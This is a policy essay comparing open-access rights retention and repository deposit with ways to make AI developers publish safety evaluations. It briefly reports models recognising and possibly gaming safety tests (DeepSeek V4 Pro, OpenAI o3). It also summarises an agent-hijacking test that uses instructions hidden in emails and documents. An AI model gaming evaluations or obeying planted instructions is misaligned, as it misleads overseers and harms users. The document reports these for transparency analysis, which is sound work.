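# Rights retention and mandatory repository deposit as a model for publishing AI safety evaluation results

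## Open-access papers and AI safety evaluations: the background

Open access is the practice of putting scholarly papers online for anyone to read and reuse without charge. Many research funders now require it of the people they fund, using rights retention and mandatory deposit. Under rights retention, authors keep enough rights in a paper to share it openly, whatever the journal's contract says. Mandatory deposit requires them to place the paper in an approved public archive, where it receives a permanent identifier.

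Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) test whether their models are dangerous, and outsiders have reason to read the results. Some laws now require developers to disclose part of this material, but each company decides what else to publish, when, and in how much detail. Research funders took a similar decision about papers away from journals, and parts of their method might also work on AI developers.

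### How papers end up behind a paywall

A researcher who writes a paper normally owns the copyright in it. Before publishing the paper, a subscription journal, funded by readers and their libraries, asks for that copyright or for an exclusive licence that restricts the author in much the same way. Most authors sign because they want to be published. They then need the publisher's permission to post their own work on a website. Publishers often give it, but with an embargo, a delay between first publication and free public access that is commonly a year.

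What an author may post also depends on the version. The accepted manuscript is the author's text after peer review and before the journal's typesetting. The version of record is the one the publisher formally declares published. cOAlition S, the group of funders behind the open-access programme Plan S, would prefer the version of record to be open access, because the publisher copyedits it and later adds any corrections or retractions. But the author already has the accepted manuscript and can share it without waiting for the publisher.

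Plan S is a set of principles for making funded research open. cOAlition S (2025) says it was founded in 2018 with twelve organisations, and it keeps full and immediate open access as the aim of its strategy for 2026 to 2030. Its guidance requires every peer-reviewed article from a member's grant to be free to read on publication, with no embargo. Members had to apply this rule to calls for funding from January 2021 at the latest.

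*Plan S* (Karatzia, 2026), the coalition's annual review, describes an informal alliance whose members remain fully responsible for their own policies. Plan S therefore applies to researchers only through their contracts with the funders that pay for their work. For instance, Portugal's Foundation for Science and Technology has, since February 2025, required authors it funds to retain rights over the accepted manuscript and deposit it immediately in the national repository network, even when the journal keeps its own version behind a paywall.

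A repository is an online archive of papers that a university, a funder or a state may run. An author can publish in an ordinary subscription journal and make a copy available in a repository at the same time. Librarians call this green open access. It costs the author nothing, as the University of Leeds' *Open access explained* notes. Under gold open access, the author or the institution pays the journal to make the article open access.

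The funders require papers to be free to read and, by default, to carry a Creative Commons Attribution (CC BY) licence. This licence lets anyone copy, share and build on the paper, even commercially, as long as they credit the author. cOAlition S specifies that the permission must be irrevocable, so a company that regretted publishing under such a licence could take down its own copy but could not make others take down theirs.

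Funders' requirements can conflict with the journal's. Slides from cOAlition S (2020) describe how the grant agreement requires deposit with a CC BY licence and no embargo, and the publisher then presents the same author with its own contract. The funders responded by ensuring that a licence, or a promise of one, already exists when the author submits the paper. cOAlition S maintains that this earlier commitment takes legal precedence over whatever the publisher asks the author to sign later. Wyber (2026), in *Joint Statement by KR21, ALLEA, LIBER and SPARC Europe*, still warned of researchers caught between funders' expectations and publishers' requirements, this time in a dispute over which European Union law should give authors a right to republish.

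### What a safety evaluation looks like

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous, or whether its safeguards hold. For example, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, for vulnerability to agent hijacking. An agent is a model that acts on a user's behalf and reads emails and documents as it works. An attacker can hijack a poorly protected agent by hiding instructions in that material, which the agent then follows.

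CAISI used four malicious tasks and three hiding places: an email, a calendar event and a document. Its testers started from 31 publicly known attacks. For each combination of model, task and hiding place, they found the attack that worked best on a separate set of practice scenarios, then ran it on the scored scenarios. The result is the percentage of scored scenarios in which the model carried out the attacker's task.

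Picking the best attack matters a lot, because almost any model will look safe against a weak one. A percentage alone is therefore hard to interpret, so a useful publication rule would have to cover the method as well as the score. Z.ai had reported no agent security results of its own.

Other tests give each model a grade. In July 2025, CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated nine as medium risk and only four as low or "controllable" risk, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, a ChinAI newsletter issue that translates the institute's later report.

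Government institutes are one of several kinds of tester. Developers run a large share of the tests themselves, partly with materials from specialists. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists what went into Anthropic's biology tests, including a virology exam and a test of evading DNA-order screening, both from the firm SecureBio, and computational biology tasks from Faculty.ai. Organisations independent of the developer also test models directly. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding such work while questions remained about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Academics test models too, usually with whatever access they can get.

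Evaluation results appear in several kinds of document. Developers usually release a model with a system card, which describes the model and reports its safety evaluations. The biology tests just mentioned take up about a dozen pages of one system card. Some developers also issue risk reports, in which they use the test results to judge how much danger their models pose overall. Outside evaluators and government institutes may also publish reports, but these don't always give much detail. According to ChinAI, CAICT anonymises most of the results it reports, so a reader can learn that some model failed badly without learning which.

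### How much developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic count. Each year, this academic team scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. One question asks whether the developer evaluated the model's risks before release and disclosed the results at release. Four of the 13 companies passed: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Results published some weeks after the model would not earn the point.

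Reproducibility was rarer still. The team counted a risk evaluation as externally reproducible if the company released the code and the prompts (the inputs given to the model), so that somebody else could run the test again. Only IBM had done so. The other answers show where disclosure thins out:

| What the company discloses about its flagship model | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability evaluations (what the model is good at) | 12 |
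| The list of risks it considered | 9 |
| The outside parties it contracted to evaluate risk | 5 |
| Results of risk evaluations, at release | 4 |
| How well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for rerunning the risk evaluation | 1 |
| Code and prompts for rerunning the safeguard tests | 0 |

The gap between 12 and 4 is revealing because these companies know how to run and publish evaluations, and nearly all do when the subject is what a model does well. Wan and colleagues attribute the gap to incentives, since capability scores help sell the product while a published risk could bring liability and lawsuits. If they are right, waiting for voluntary disclosure to improve is not very promising.

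The figure of 4 in 13 may make the industry look more open than it is. The team contacted 23 companies, but ten went unscored, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Baidu, and companies that decline a transparency survey are probably not the most open ones. The scores cover one flagship model per company as of May 2025, and the developers have since replaced those models. Seven companies completed their own reports, in which they could disclose information for the first time, while the team scored the other six, including Anthropic, from material they had already made public. The index measures only disclosure, so a company with no points for risk evaluation may have tested its model thoroughly without publishing the results.

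The average score also fell, from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Some of the drop comes from a harder test, because the team had replaced more than half of the questions and tightened others. The set of companies had changed too.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) is consistent with the transparency figures. It found major gaps in risk-assessment disclosure at xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, and placed those five well behind the three leading companies.

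SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. Reuters reported the findings in October 2026, and China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises them. SemiAnalysis found published safety results that it could match to the specific model for 31 releases. For nine of these, or 1.1% of all 857 models, the result was available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models. The remaining 13 had some disclosure, but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to a specific model.

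The 3.6% and 4-in-13 figures measure different things, so they don't show that Chinese developers are about a ninth as open as everyone else. The index counts companies and covers one prominent model from each, while SemiAnalysis counted releases. Its nine companies had 857 releases, an average of 95 each, so many of these must be minor variants or small models that no developer anywhere would document at length. The count also goes back to 2021, before it was common to publish safety tests. American releases counted the same way might also have a low rate.

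This count also omits private testing, as the China Economic Review summary acknowledges. It may omit work by outsiders too, since it covers what the companies themselves have disclosed. Such work includes CAISI's hijacking test of GLM-5.2 and CAICT's grades. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes a third example, in which a research lab examined whether Chinese models recognise when they are being tested. The reasoning produced by DeepSeek's V4 Pro included a remark that the scenario was probably fictional. The public therefore knows somewhat more about Chinese models than 31 results in 857 would suggest, though some of that information came from people whom the developer did not choose and could not stop.

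Developers published a result in 31 cases, but only nine of those results were available by launch, when customers were first deciding whether to use the model and critics might still have objected to its release. The delay for the other 22 resembled a publisher's embargo, except that no rule limited its length.

### The proposal

To apply the repository model to AI, a body with leverage over a developer would require it to deposit the results of its safety evaluations in a public repository, openly licensed and without delay. That body might be a government that regulates the developer, or a customer or funder whose money it wants. The developer would accept this duty before it signed contracts with evaluators or settled its own confidentiality rules, and the duty would override any conflicting company policy, just as funders intend their grant terms to override a journal's contract. Nobody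 appears to have published such a proposal in full, so anyone arguing for it has to combine elements of grant agreements, evaluators' contracts, disclosure laws and the rules of other industries. They also have to address the developer's trade secrets and the chance that a published result will help an attacker, two problems that seldom arise with journal articles.

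## How retained rights and compulsory deposit make papers public

The funders' earlier licence, or promise of one, is most secure when the publisher knows about it. It helps readers only if someone also deposits a copy of the paper in a repository.

### From the grant to the public copy

cOAlition S announced its Rights Retention Strategy in July 2020, and its members began changing their grant terms the following January. Wellcome, a British charity that funds health research, wrote the licence straight into its conditions. Its grant holders "hereby grant a CC BY Public Copyright Licence to all future" accepted manuscripts. If they let anyone else own the copyright, they must make sure the new owner grants the same licence. Wellcome applied the clause to existing grants as well as new ones.

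In July 2020 cOAlition S wrote to about 150 publishers that together publish most of the articles its members fund. It asked them to let every author post the accepted manuscript on publication under a CC BY licence. Some, such as the Royal Society, already did. For publishers that refused, the letter served as formal notice that authors funded by cOAlition S members would already have licensed their manuscripts before submitting them, or would already be bound to license them.

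Authors give a second notice when they submit a paper. They name the funder and the grant, and state that they have applied a CC BY licence to any accepted manuscript arising from the submission. cOAlition S (2020) warns that calling the submission itself CC BY is not enough. The submitted draft needs no open licence, because the statement is about the accepted manuscript, which doesn't exist yet.

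Suppose a biologist with a Wellcome grant sends a paper to a subscription journal that normally imposes a twelve-month embargo. The dates might run like this:

| Date | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | cOAlition S writes to the publisher | The publisher knows the funders' terms |
| 1 March 2022 | The grant begins | The licence covers all future accepted manuscripts |
| 10 January 2024 | The biologist submits the paper with the statement | The publisher has notice about this particular paper |
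| 3 June 2024 | The journal accepts the paper after peer review | The accepted manuscript now exists, and the licence applies to it |
| 10 June 2024 | The publisher sends its contract | The biologist checks it for an embargo before signing |
| 12 June 2024 | The biologist deposits the manuscript | The repository holds a copy that readers cannot yet open |
| 15 July 2024 | The journal publishes the article | The repository opens its copy the same day |

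Under the journal's usual terms, readers without a subscription would have waited until 15 July 2025.

If the biologist leaves the statement out, the outcome depends on what else the submission mentioned. cOAlition S concedes that a publisher who saw neither the licence nor the funder's name had no clear notice. If that publisher kept demanding that the repository take the manuscript down, the funder would probably not fight. If the submission named Wellcome but omitted the licence wording, cOAlition S would help resist a takedown demand, because it had already told the publisher by letter what Wellcome funding means.

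### A licence or a promise of one

Wellcome's grant terms contain a prior licence, which covers the future manuscript without any further step by the grantee. Other coalition members impose a prior obligation, which requires grantees to license the paper themselves later. The coalition claims that both take precedence over a later contract, but this claim is much easier to defend for the prior licence.

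Under Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, people can license works they have yet to create. The licence then binds anyone who later acquires the copyright, except a buyer who paid in good faith and had no notice of it. A publisher that takes over the copyright in the biologist's paper is therefore bound by the CC BY licence unless that exception applies. The letter and the statement are meant to give the publisher notice, so that it cannot use the exception. Under American law, a written licence signed by the copyright owner prevails over a later transfer whether or not the publisher knew of it.

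A prior obligation binds only the person who accepted it. Suppose the biologist's funder had relied on one, and the biologist signed an exclusive contract on 10 June without having licensed anything. The publisher would control the rights, and the biologist would have nothing left to license on publication day. The funder could treat this as a breach of the grant, while the publisher could demand the removal of any copy in a repository. The biologist, as the only party to both agreements, would be answerable to both the funder and the publisher.

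Authors declare in the submission statement that they have applied the licence, which narrows this gap. An author under a prior obligation who includes the statement can argue that a licence existed before the contract, and has a much weaker case without it.

Ownership can still be a problem under a prior licence. The university usually signs the grant agreement, but the researcher may own the copyright, and the university cannot license a work it does not own. *Rights Retention Strategy or How to End a Mexican Stand Off* (Stoica, 2024) describes how universities deal with this by recognising that academics own their papers and receiving in return a non-exclusive, irrevocable licence to make the papers public under CC BY. The policy covers staff even when no funder requires open access, but they can opt out.

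Stoica, of the University of Edinburgh, also reports that some publishers now state that their agreements override any earlier licence. Such a clause can put the author in breach of contract, but it can hardly withdraw a permission that the public already holds and the author cannot revoke. Edinburgh's lawyers advise that a publisher who knows of the university's licence and still insists on an exclusive one is procuring a breach of contract, for which the university could sue. This is advice from one side's lawyers, and neither Stoica nor cOAlition S cites a court ruling that settles the matter.

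A valid licence does not protect an author who signs a conflicting agreement with a journal. Rooryck and Rumsey (2022), in *Rights Retention Strategy*, warn that an author who agrees to a journal's embargo breaches the grant. The library might still be free to post the manuscript under the CC BY licence, but the author would have made two incompatible promises.

### How publishers responded

Publishers have long used embargoes to protect their subscription income (Shaw, 2026, *Ready to Publish?*). A free copy on publication day removes that protection. In 2021 about sixty publishers issued a joint statement against the rights retention strategy. cOAlition S replied that the strategy restored long-standing academic freedoms.

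Rooryck, then cOAlition S's executive director, and Rumsey, of the British universities' digital agency Jisc, accept that a journal may reject a paper outright because it carries a rights retention statement. They object to less transparent methods. Some publishers deleted the statement from the article. Others asked authors to agree to pay for open access before they could continue with a submission, even where the funder would not cover the fee.

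Some publishers also showed authors the contract only at acceptance. By then an author may have waited months for peer review, and withdrawing means starting again elsewhere. cOAlition S wrote to 150 publishers asking them to state their conditions at submission, and European university associations complained publicly about opaque communication. Rooryck and Rumsey were campaigning for the strategy and gave no figures, so their account shows that these things happened but not how often.

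A publisher can also charge for the repository copy. In 2023 the American Chemical Society introduced a $2,500 fee for authors who wanted to post an accepted manuscript without an embargo, which could apply even to those using a repository to avoid a publication fee.

Universities that adopted their own policies seem to have met less resistance. Harvard introduced an early version in 2008, and according to Stoica its researchers have had no difficulty publishing where they want. In 2022 Edinburgh became the first UK university to adopt such a policy. Its head of legal services signed letters to 15 major publishers and then to another 150, which staff sent by both recorded delivery and email. About a tenth replied, mostly with polite acknowledgements.

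The other nine-tenths stayed silent, which makes it harder for them to plead ignorance later but does not amount to consent. The opt-out may also partly explain the lack of disputes, because an author whose preferred journal refuses the terms can exempt that paper from the policy.

### Rights that a journal contract cannot remove

In several European countries, copyright law gives authors a secondary publication right, which lets them republish their own work even after they have given a publisher exclusive rights. In Germany, if at least half of the funding for the research was public, the author may post the accepted manuscript of an article for non-commercial purposes twelve months after first publication, and any contract term to the contrary is void. Dutch law gives authors a similar right after a "reasonable period" if Dutch public money paid for at least part of the research. France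 limits the wait to six months in science and medicine and twelve in the humanities and social sciences.

These authors need no grant clause, letter or statement, and their publishers gain nothing by inserting an embargo longer than the law allows. But the laws require a delay that Plan S forbids. They also allow authors to post their papers but don't require them to. The European Union has no common version of this right, hence the dispute Wyber described over which law should contain one.

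In the United States, when a university accepts a federal grant, the government acquires a "federal purpose license" over the resulting work. Authors Alliance's *Grant Accounting as Publishing Policy* (2026) identifies this as the main legal basis on which federal agencies put funded articles in public repositories. The licence is already in place when the author starts writing, and it applies whether or not the author mentions it.

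The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, uses this licence for its public access policy, which has allowed no embargo since July 2025. *The National Institutes of Health Public Access Policy* (2024) records a proposal to put the right into the notice of each award, so that grantees would not need to do anything further. Authors would grant a matching licence when they deposited a manuscript, including permission to convert it into machine-readable formats. Public comments were divided, and some publishers objected that conversion could undermine existing copyright agreements.

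NIH did not propose that authors use any particular open licence. Readers can therefore open a manuscript in the NIH archive, but they do not necessarily have the right to republish or adapt it, which CC BY would give them.

The government's licence protects the copy once a journal has accepted the paper, but publishers keep strong leverage because they can still refuse papers. Shaw reports that some now require authors with federal funding to choose paid open access, at up to $12,850 an article, and that journals allowing immediate sharing of the accepted manuscript are relatively uncommon. Researchers may therefore have to pay, break the policy, or publish somewhere else.

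### Depositing the paper and checking that it is there

Marcum (2026) points out in *NIH Finally Gets Serious About Preprints* that papers by NIH's own staff end up behind paywalls even though they have no copyright in the United States. Publishers can't forbid anyone in the country to share the manuscripts, but readers can't find a copy if nobody has posted one. This is why funders require deposit as well as retained rights.

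NIH requires deposit of the accepted manuscript in its archive, PubMed Central, which releases it on the official date of publication. Because deposit and release are separate steps, nobody has to remember to release the paper on publication day. PubMed Central also takes the final published article directly from some journals. The rule covers any peer-reviewed article that NIH funded even in part, including one that describes infrastructure and reports no research findings.

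NIH also had to define the publication date. Its 2008 policy counted the embargo from online or print publication, whichever came later. If a journal put an article online in March 2024 and printed it that September, a twelve-month embargo could run until September 2025, a year and a half after subscribers first read it. The current policy uses the date the final edited version first appears in either form, so the free copy would be due in March 2024.

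NIH applies the policy based on when the journal accepted the paper, regardless of the grant's age. It wanted to avoid running two policies side by side for years, with some new articles under embargo and others free to read immediately.

A manuscript in a repository could keep circulating after the journal has corrected or retracted the article. PubMed Central deals with this by linking each article to later notices and marking retracted ones with a banner and a watermark. This answers one of the main objections to relying on the author's version, at least in an archive with enough staff to keep up with the notices.

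cOAlition S's members check compliance mostly by matching databases. They use grant records, a registry of published articles, and services that look for free copies online. These tools miss things. Dimensions, the database behind the coalition's yearly totals, shows whether an article is free to read, but it can't show whether the article has an open licence or became free on publication day. Some funders therefore do more work by hand. The Gates Foundation found its repository copies by following up with grantees whose papers had not complied.

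Each funder decides what to do about a breach. cOAlition S's guidance allows members to withhold grant money, to disregard non-compliant papers when the author next applies, or to exclude the author from future calls. A researcher who ignores the terms can also put their university in breach of its grant agreement. NIH, which has used money most directly, began in 2013 to delay the next year's payment on grants whose papers were missing from PubMed Central.

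### How much the rules changed

NIH offers the clearest before-and-after comparison because it tried a voluntary policy first. It introduced that policy in 2005, and early the next year it told Congress that authors had deposited fewer than 4% of eligible papers. Congress made deposit compulsory from April 2008, with an embargo of up to twelve months. Over the next four years, the deposit rate rose to roughly three-quarters. It passed 80% after NIH began holding back payments.

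Most of the increase came when deposit became a legal duty, and the threat of delayed payments seems to account for some of the rest. More journals also started depositing papers for their authors, universities hired staff to help, and researchers facing a delayed payment deposited old papers. But a general shift towards openness would hardly explain a rise from under 4% to about 75% in so few years. By 2024 the policy had made more than 1.5 million articles free to read.

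The Plan S figures are harder to interpret. According to cOAlition S's *Annual Review 2024* (2025), 73% of articles funded by its members were open access in 2021 and 82% in 2024. Worldwide, the share was 56% in 2022, 60% in 2023 and 53% in 2024. cOAlition S's members were well ahead of the worldwide share, but they might have been ahead without Plan S. Many are large funders in rich countries, whose researchers work at universities that can afford publishing deals. The series also starts in 2021, when funders were already introducing the new grant terms, so there is no earlier baseline.

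A bigger problem for crediting rights retention with the growth is that the share of all articles open through a repository fell from 12% in 2021 to 6% in 2024. Over the same years, the share published openly in subscription journals, usually under deals between publishers and institutions, rose from 24% to 35%, and the share in fully open-access journals rose from 34% to 41%. cOAlition S itself says much of the growth came through subscription journals and these deals.

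The 6% is only an approximate measure of rights retention. Dimensions gives each article a single label, so its repository category leaves out papers that are also free on the publisher's site. The category also includes preprints, which authors can post without waiting for a journal or retaining rights in the accepted manuscript. In 2024, 37,856 articles remained closed, three times as many as were open through a repository. Some may predate a funder's new terms, but these are the papers that the route should have made public.

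Four members supplied more detailed figures for articles published in 2024:

| Funder | Articles | Free to read | Meeting all Plan S terms | Repository route, number of compliant articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation | 3,479 | 90% | 82% | 69 |
| Dutch Research Council | 5,616 | 90% | 69% | 104 |
| Howard Hughes Medical Institute | 477 | 97% | 90% | 24 |
| UK Research and Innovation | 28,398 | 87% | 72% | 239 |

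The difference between the two percentages is worth monitoring. At the Dutch Research Council, 1,150 articles were free to read but missed another requirement, such as the open licence or immediate access, so a check only for whether a copy existed would have passed them all.

Across the four funders, the repository route accounts for 436 of 27,770 compliant articles, or 1.6%. The true number of deposits is higher, because the Gates Foundation warns that it may have missed some and UK Research and Innovation's 2024 data were incomplete. Even if the true number were several times larger, the route would still be minor.

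Rights retention may still have given funders leverage over publishers. cOAlition S explains that it never required the published version to be open because its members would then have had to pay whatever the publisher charged. With the accepted manuscript as a fallback, a funder can refuse a price it considers unfair and still get a free copy. A publisher that knows this has reason to offer a better deal. An independent study of Plan S's first five years, which the annual review summarises, credits the programme with getting publishers to negotiate and calls rights retention potentially game-changing, but says a full measurement needs more time.

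That explanation fits the combination of few deposits and many deals, but so does a simpler one, in which publishers found they could earn well from open access and would have signed the deals anyway. To distinguish between the two, researchers would need to know how many submissions carried the statement, how many journals rejected or challenged them, and how many of those manuscripts became public on time. The annual review gives none of these figures.

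### The rules at the end of 2026

The funders no longer rely on mandates alone. cOAlition S's *Strategy 2026-2030* (2025) commits its 28 members to working "beyond mandates and funding conditions" because no single model suits everyone. For 2026 and 2027, the members plan to revise the Plan S principles, with more attention to preprints and to journals that charge neither authors nor readers. They also want to better monitor what their policies achieve. Their leaders will set the priorities for 2028 to 2030 in light of those two years.

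cOAlition S's new strategy does not mention rights retention. Existing grant terms stay in force until individual funders change them, but the method is clearly less central than it was in 2020. Chemistry World's *What next for open access as Coalition S scales back its ambitions?* calls the new approach more flexible and notes that publishing remains far more closed than the group had intended. Cost is one reason for the change. cOAlition S acknowledges that publication fees and institutional deals expanded open access but also raised spending and shut out poorer institutions.

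In the United States, the access rule has become stricter while funding for compliance is uncertain. NIH's *Accelerating Access to Research Results* (2025) moved the end of the embargo up from 31 December 2025 to 1 July. Publishers' fees then became the main complaint. In *NIH open-access rule could cost researchers $104M a year, analysis finds*, Twenter (2026) reports one estimate of the possible cost. Ryus and Melnick (2026) argue in *The NIH 2025 Public Access Policy* that the policy widens access for readers but may create new barriers for researchers who can't afford to publish.

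According to R&D World, NIH does not let grantees use grant money for a fee that a journal charges only because a manuscript falls under the policy. Ordinary publication fees are still allowed. NIH announced that it would cap them from the 2026 fiscal year, but that year began in October 2025 without a final policy. In January 2026, NIH reported in *ICYMI* (2026) that it had received more than 900 comments on the plan, and it promised a decision during the year.

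In May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed going further. Its draft rule for all federal grants would disallow publication costs unless a statute expressly requires them or the agency approves them in advance, case by case (OMB, 2026). OMB argues that publishing often serves the reputation of researchers and institutions more than the purpose of the grant. Authors Alliance reads the draft as aimed particularly at open-access fees. It also asks whether "case by case" means one approval in the grant budget or a separate one for every article, which would amount to a ban for most authors.

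The draft does not change the federal purpose licence. If OMB adopted it, researchers would still have to make their manuscripts public immediately but could rarely use grant money to pay a journal to allow this. Publishers would then have to either accept free copies or turn away authors with federal funding, unless those authors could pay the fee from other funds.

Congress has temporarily blocked the rule. Section 157 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) bars OMB from issuing it, or one substantially like it, through 11 December 2026. President Trump signed the stopgap law on 2 September, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026), and the existing rules on publication costs apply in the meantime. As of 5 December, Congress could still extend the freeze in the next funding law or let it lapse.

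On 3 December, NIH announced that it intends to propose requiring its own scientists and its grantees to post each paper publicly as a preprint when they submit it to a journal. At that point no publisher has accepted the work or presented a contract, so there is no embargo to override. The public would get an unreviewed version, but Marcum notes that the statute behind NIH's policy requires access to peer-reviewed manuscripts. Authors would still have to deposit the accepted manuscript unless NIH decides that a preprint with its own peer review can satisfy the law.

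## Which parts of the route have a counterpart in AI evaluation

The Plan S route has four roles: funder, author, publisher and repository. A safety evaluation also has a funder and an author, and often somebody who would rather keep the results private. The table shows who fills each role in three common cases.

| Role in the Plan S route | Developer testing its own model | Outside evaluator under contract | Grant-funded academic or public institute |
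|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | The developer | Often the developer, sometimes a donor or government | A research funder or government |
| Author | The developer's staff | The evaluator | The academic or the institute |
| Publisher (whoever can restrict release) | No outside party | The developer, through the contract | A journal, or the developer if it gave special access |
| Repository | Usually the developer's website | The evaluator's or developer's website | A university archive or the institute's website |

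When a developer tests its own model, one company fills every role. An outside evaluator is much closer to the biologist with the Wellcome grant, because it may want to publish its results and its contract may prevent it from doing so. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, out of concern for their trade secrets.

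Unlike a publisher, a developer can also prevent an evaluator from getting results in the first place. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that outside evaluators need access to the models and the developers' permission to assess them, so an evaluator who is turned away may have nothing to publish. A biologist whose paper is turned down by one journal can still send it to another.

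### A right to publish is not a duty to publish

cOAlition S designed rights retention to give researchers a free choice of journal, which assumes that they want to publish. Academics usually do, since their careers depend on it.

Suppose a developer tests its own model and finds that the safeguards fail against a well-known attack, and its employees write the report. American copyright law treats an employer as the author of what its staff write as part of their jobs, so the company already has every right that a retention clause could give it. If it decides not to publish the report, such a clause will not change that decision.

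In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, far more developers disclosed capability scores than risk evaluations. Developers generally have the same rights over both kinds of result, so a lack of rights can hardly explain the difference.

A specialist firm that supplies test questions might forbid the developer to print them, although the developer could normally still publish its score. A safety researcher at the developer who wanted to publish against its wishes would resemble a blocked author, but would have no copyright to retain. Edinburgh's academics can license their papers because their university recognises that they own them. A developer could make the same concession to its staff, but it would be choosing to allow publication, and confidentiality clauses in their contracts could still stop them.

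Open-access rules mostly leave the decision to publish with the researcher. *Open science in Horizon Europe*, a guide from REA, the agency that manages many of the European Union's research grants, says that researchers are "not obliged to publish their results in publications", but that any publication should be open access. Grantees have a general duty to disseminate their results, but they may keep them closed to exploit them commercially. They may also withhold data to protect trade secrets or security, as long as they explain the restriction in their data management plan. An AI developer under the same terms could probably find a reason to withhold almost any result it disliked.

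In 2014 the German state of Baden-Württemberg told its universities to make academics use their secondary publication right, and the University of Konstanz ordered its staff to post their articles in its repository. Several professors challenged the order. In March 2026 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down the state law (BVerfG, 2026). It reasoned that federal law leaves authors free not to use the right, and that by removing this freedom the state had legislated on copyright, which only the federal parliament may do.

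Even the Konstanz rule applied only to articles that had already appeared in a journal. The state government had argued that it could limit academics' freedom at least where they had already chosen to publish. A developer that withholds an evaluation has not made that choice, so a rule modelled on Konstanz's would not cover that evaluation.

### Copyright covers the report but not the result

If a report says that a model carried out 14 of 20 malicious tasks, copyright protects the report's wording but not the score. The Ninth Circuit's *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, a model instruction for juries in American federal courts, states that only the expression of a fact can be copyrighted. Stanford's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co* records that the US Supreme Court, in a dispute over telephone listings, held that raw data are uncopyrightable facts.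 A journalist who learns the score therefore doesn't need anyone's permission under copyright law to print it.

The developer keeps the score secret by other means. It stores the file on its own servers, has staff and contractors sign confidentiality agreements, and may be able to sue under trade secret law if somebody leaks it. A CC BY licence on every future evaluation report would let the public share the reports, but it would not give outsiders a copy or, by itself, release a contractor from a promise of confidentiality.

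The German government did try to use copyright against the release of classified reports on its military mission in Afghanistan. It had released redacted summaries, and when a newspaper group published the full reports, the government sued for copyright infringement. According to Wolters Kluwer's *A matter of perspective*, an adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) questioned whether a state could use copyright to keep military information confidential at all. In *Funke Medien v Germany* (2019), the CJEU left it to the German courts to decide whether copyright covered the reports.

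An open licence would stop a developer from making a similar claim over the text of a report it had licensed, but this matters only once somebody outside the developer has a copy.

Copyright might work better on the tests themselves. It can protect questions and code, so the owner of a popular test could license it on condition that users publish their scores. A developer that disliked the condition could use a different test or write its own, so this would work only for tests that customers or regulators insisted on.

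### Who pays for the tests

A research funder can require a biologist to deposit a paper because the biologist wants the funder's money. Large AI developers pay for their own testing, so there is no grant agreement that could include a deposit clause.

Developers may also pay for outside evaluations. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and that Anthropic thought pooled or government funding would be better. Plan S funders want the work they fund published, but an evaluation's results might embarrass the developer that paid for it.

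The developer may still agree to openness. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR, a nonprofit evaluator to which the company had begun giving employee-like access, would publish the results of its risk assessments. But this depends on Anthropic's willingness to host METR, and a developer that fears bad results has less reason to offer such terms.

Under other funding arrangements, somebody else sets the conditions. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists four options for who develops evaluations: governments alone, governments working with contractors, third parties funded by grants, and AI companies. In the first three, the payer could require deposit much as Wellcome does. It could even write the rule into a public institute's founding terms, so that staff would not have to negotiate it for each report.

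This gives the funder power over the evaluator but not over the developer. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The British government could order an institute it funds to publish every result, but the institute would have no results for a model it never received. Testers can avoid this problem when a model is available to everyone, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Tests that need unreleased models or internal records still require the developer's cooperation.

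Baden-Württemberg imposed its duty by law and did not need a grant agreement, but it still justified the duty partly by pointing out that the state had paid for the research. Legislators could not make that argument about a company that funds its own tests. They would need another justification, most obviously the danger the model poses to people outside the company.

### Evaluations have no accepted manuscript

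A journal article's author and publisher both want the public to read it, but they disagree about who may have a copy, when, and at what price. Removing the embargo gives more people the same findings. An evaluation report, however, may contain information that even a fairly open developer would not want everyone to read. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. A deposit rule for these reports therefore needs a way to handle redactions, which Plan S hardly needed.

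Peer review also produces a definite text, the accepted manuscript. Once the journal accepts the paper, everyone knows which file the author has to deposit.

Evaluations have no equivalent moment, and the result can depend heavily on when somebody runs the test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of OpenAI's o3 model in which the rate at which the model mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. A developer could truthfully report either figure. Worrying behaviour can also appear halfway through training and leave no visible trace by release.

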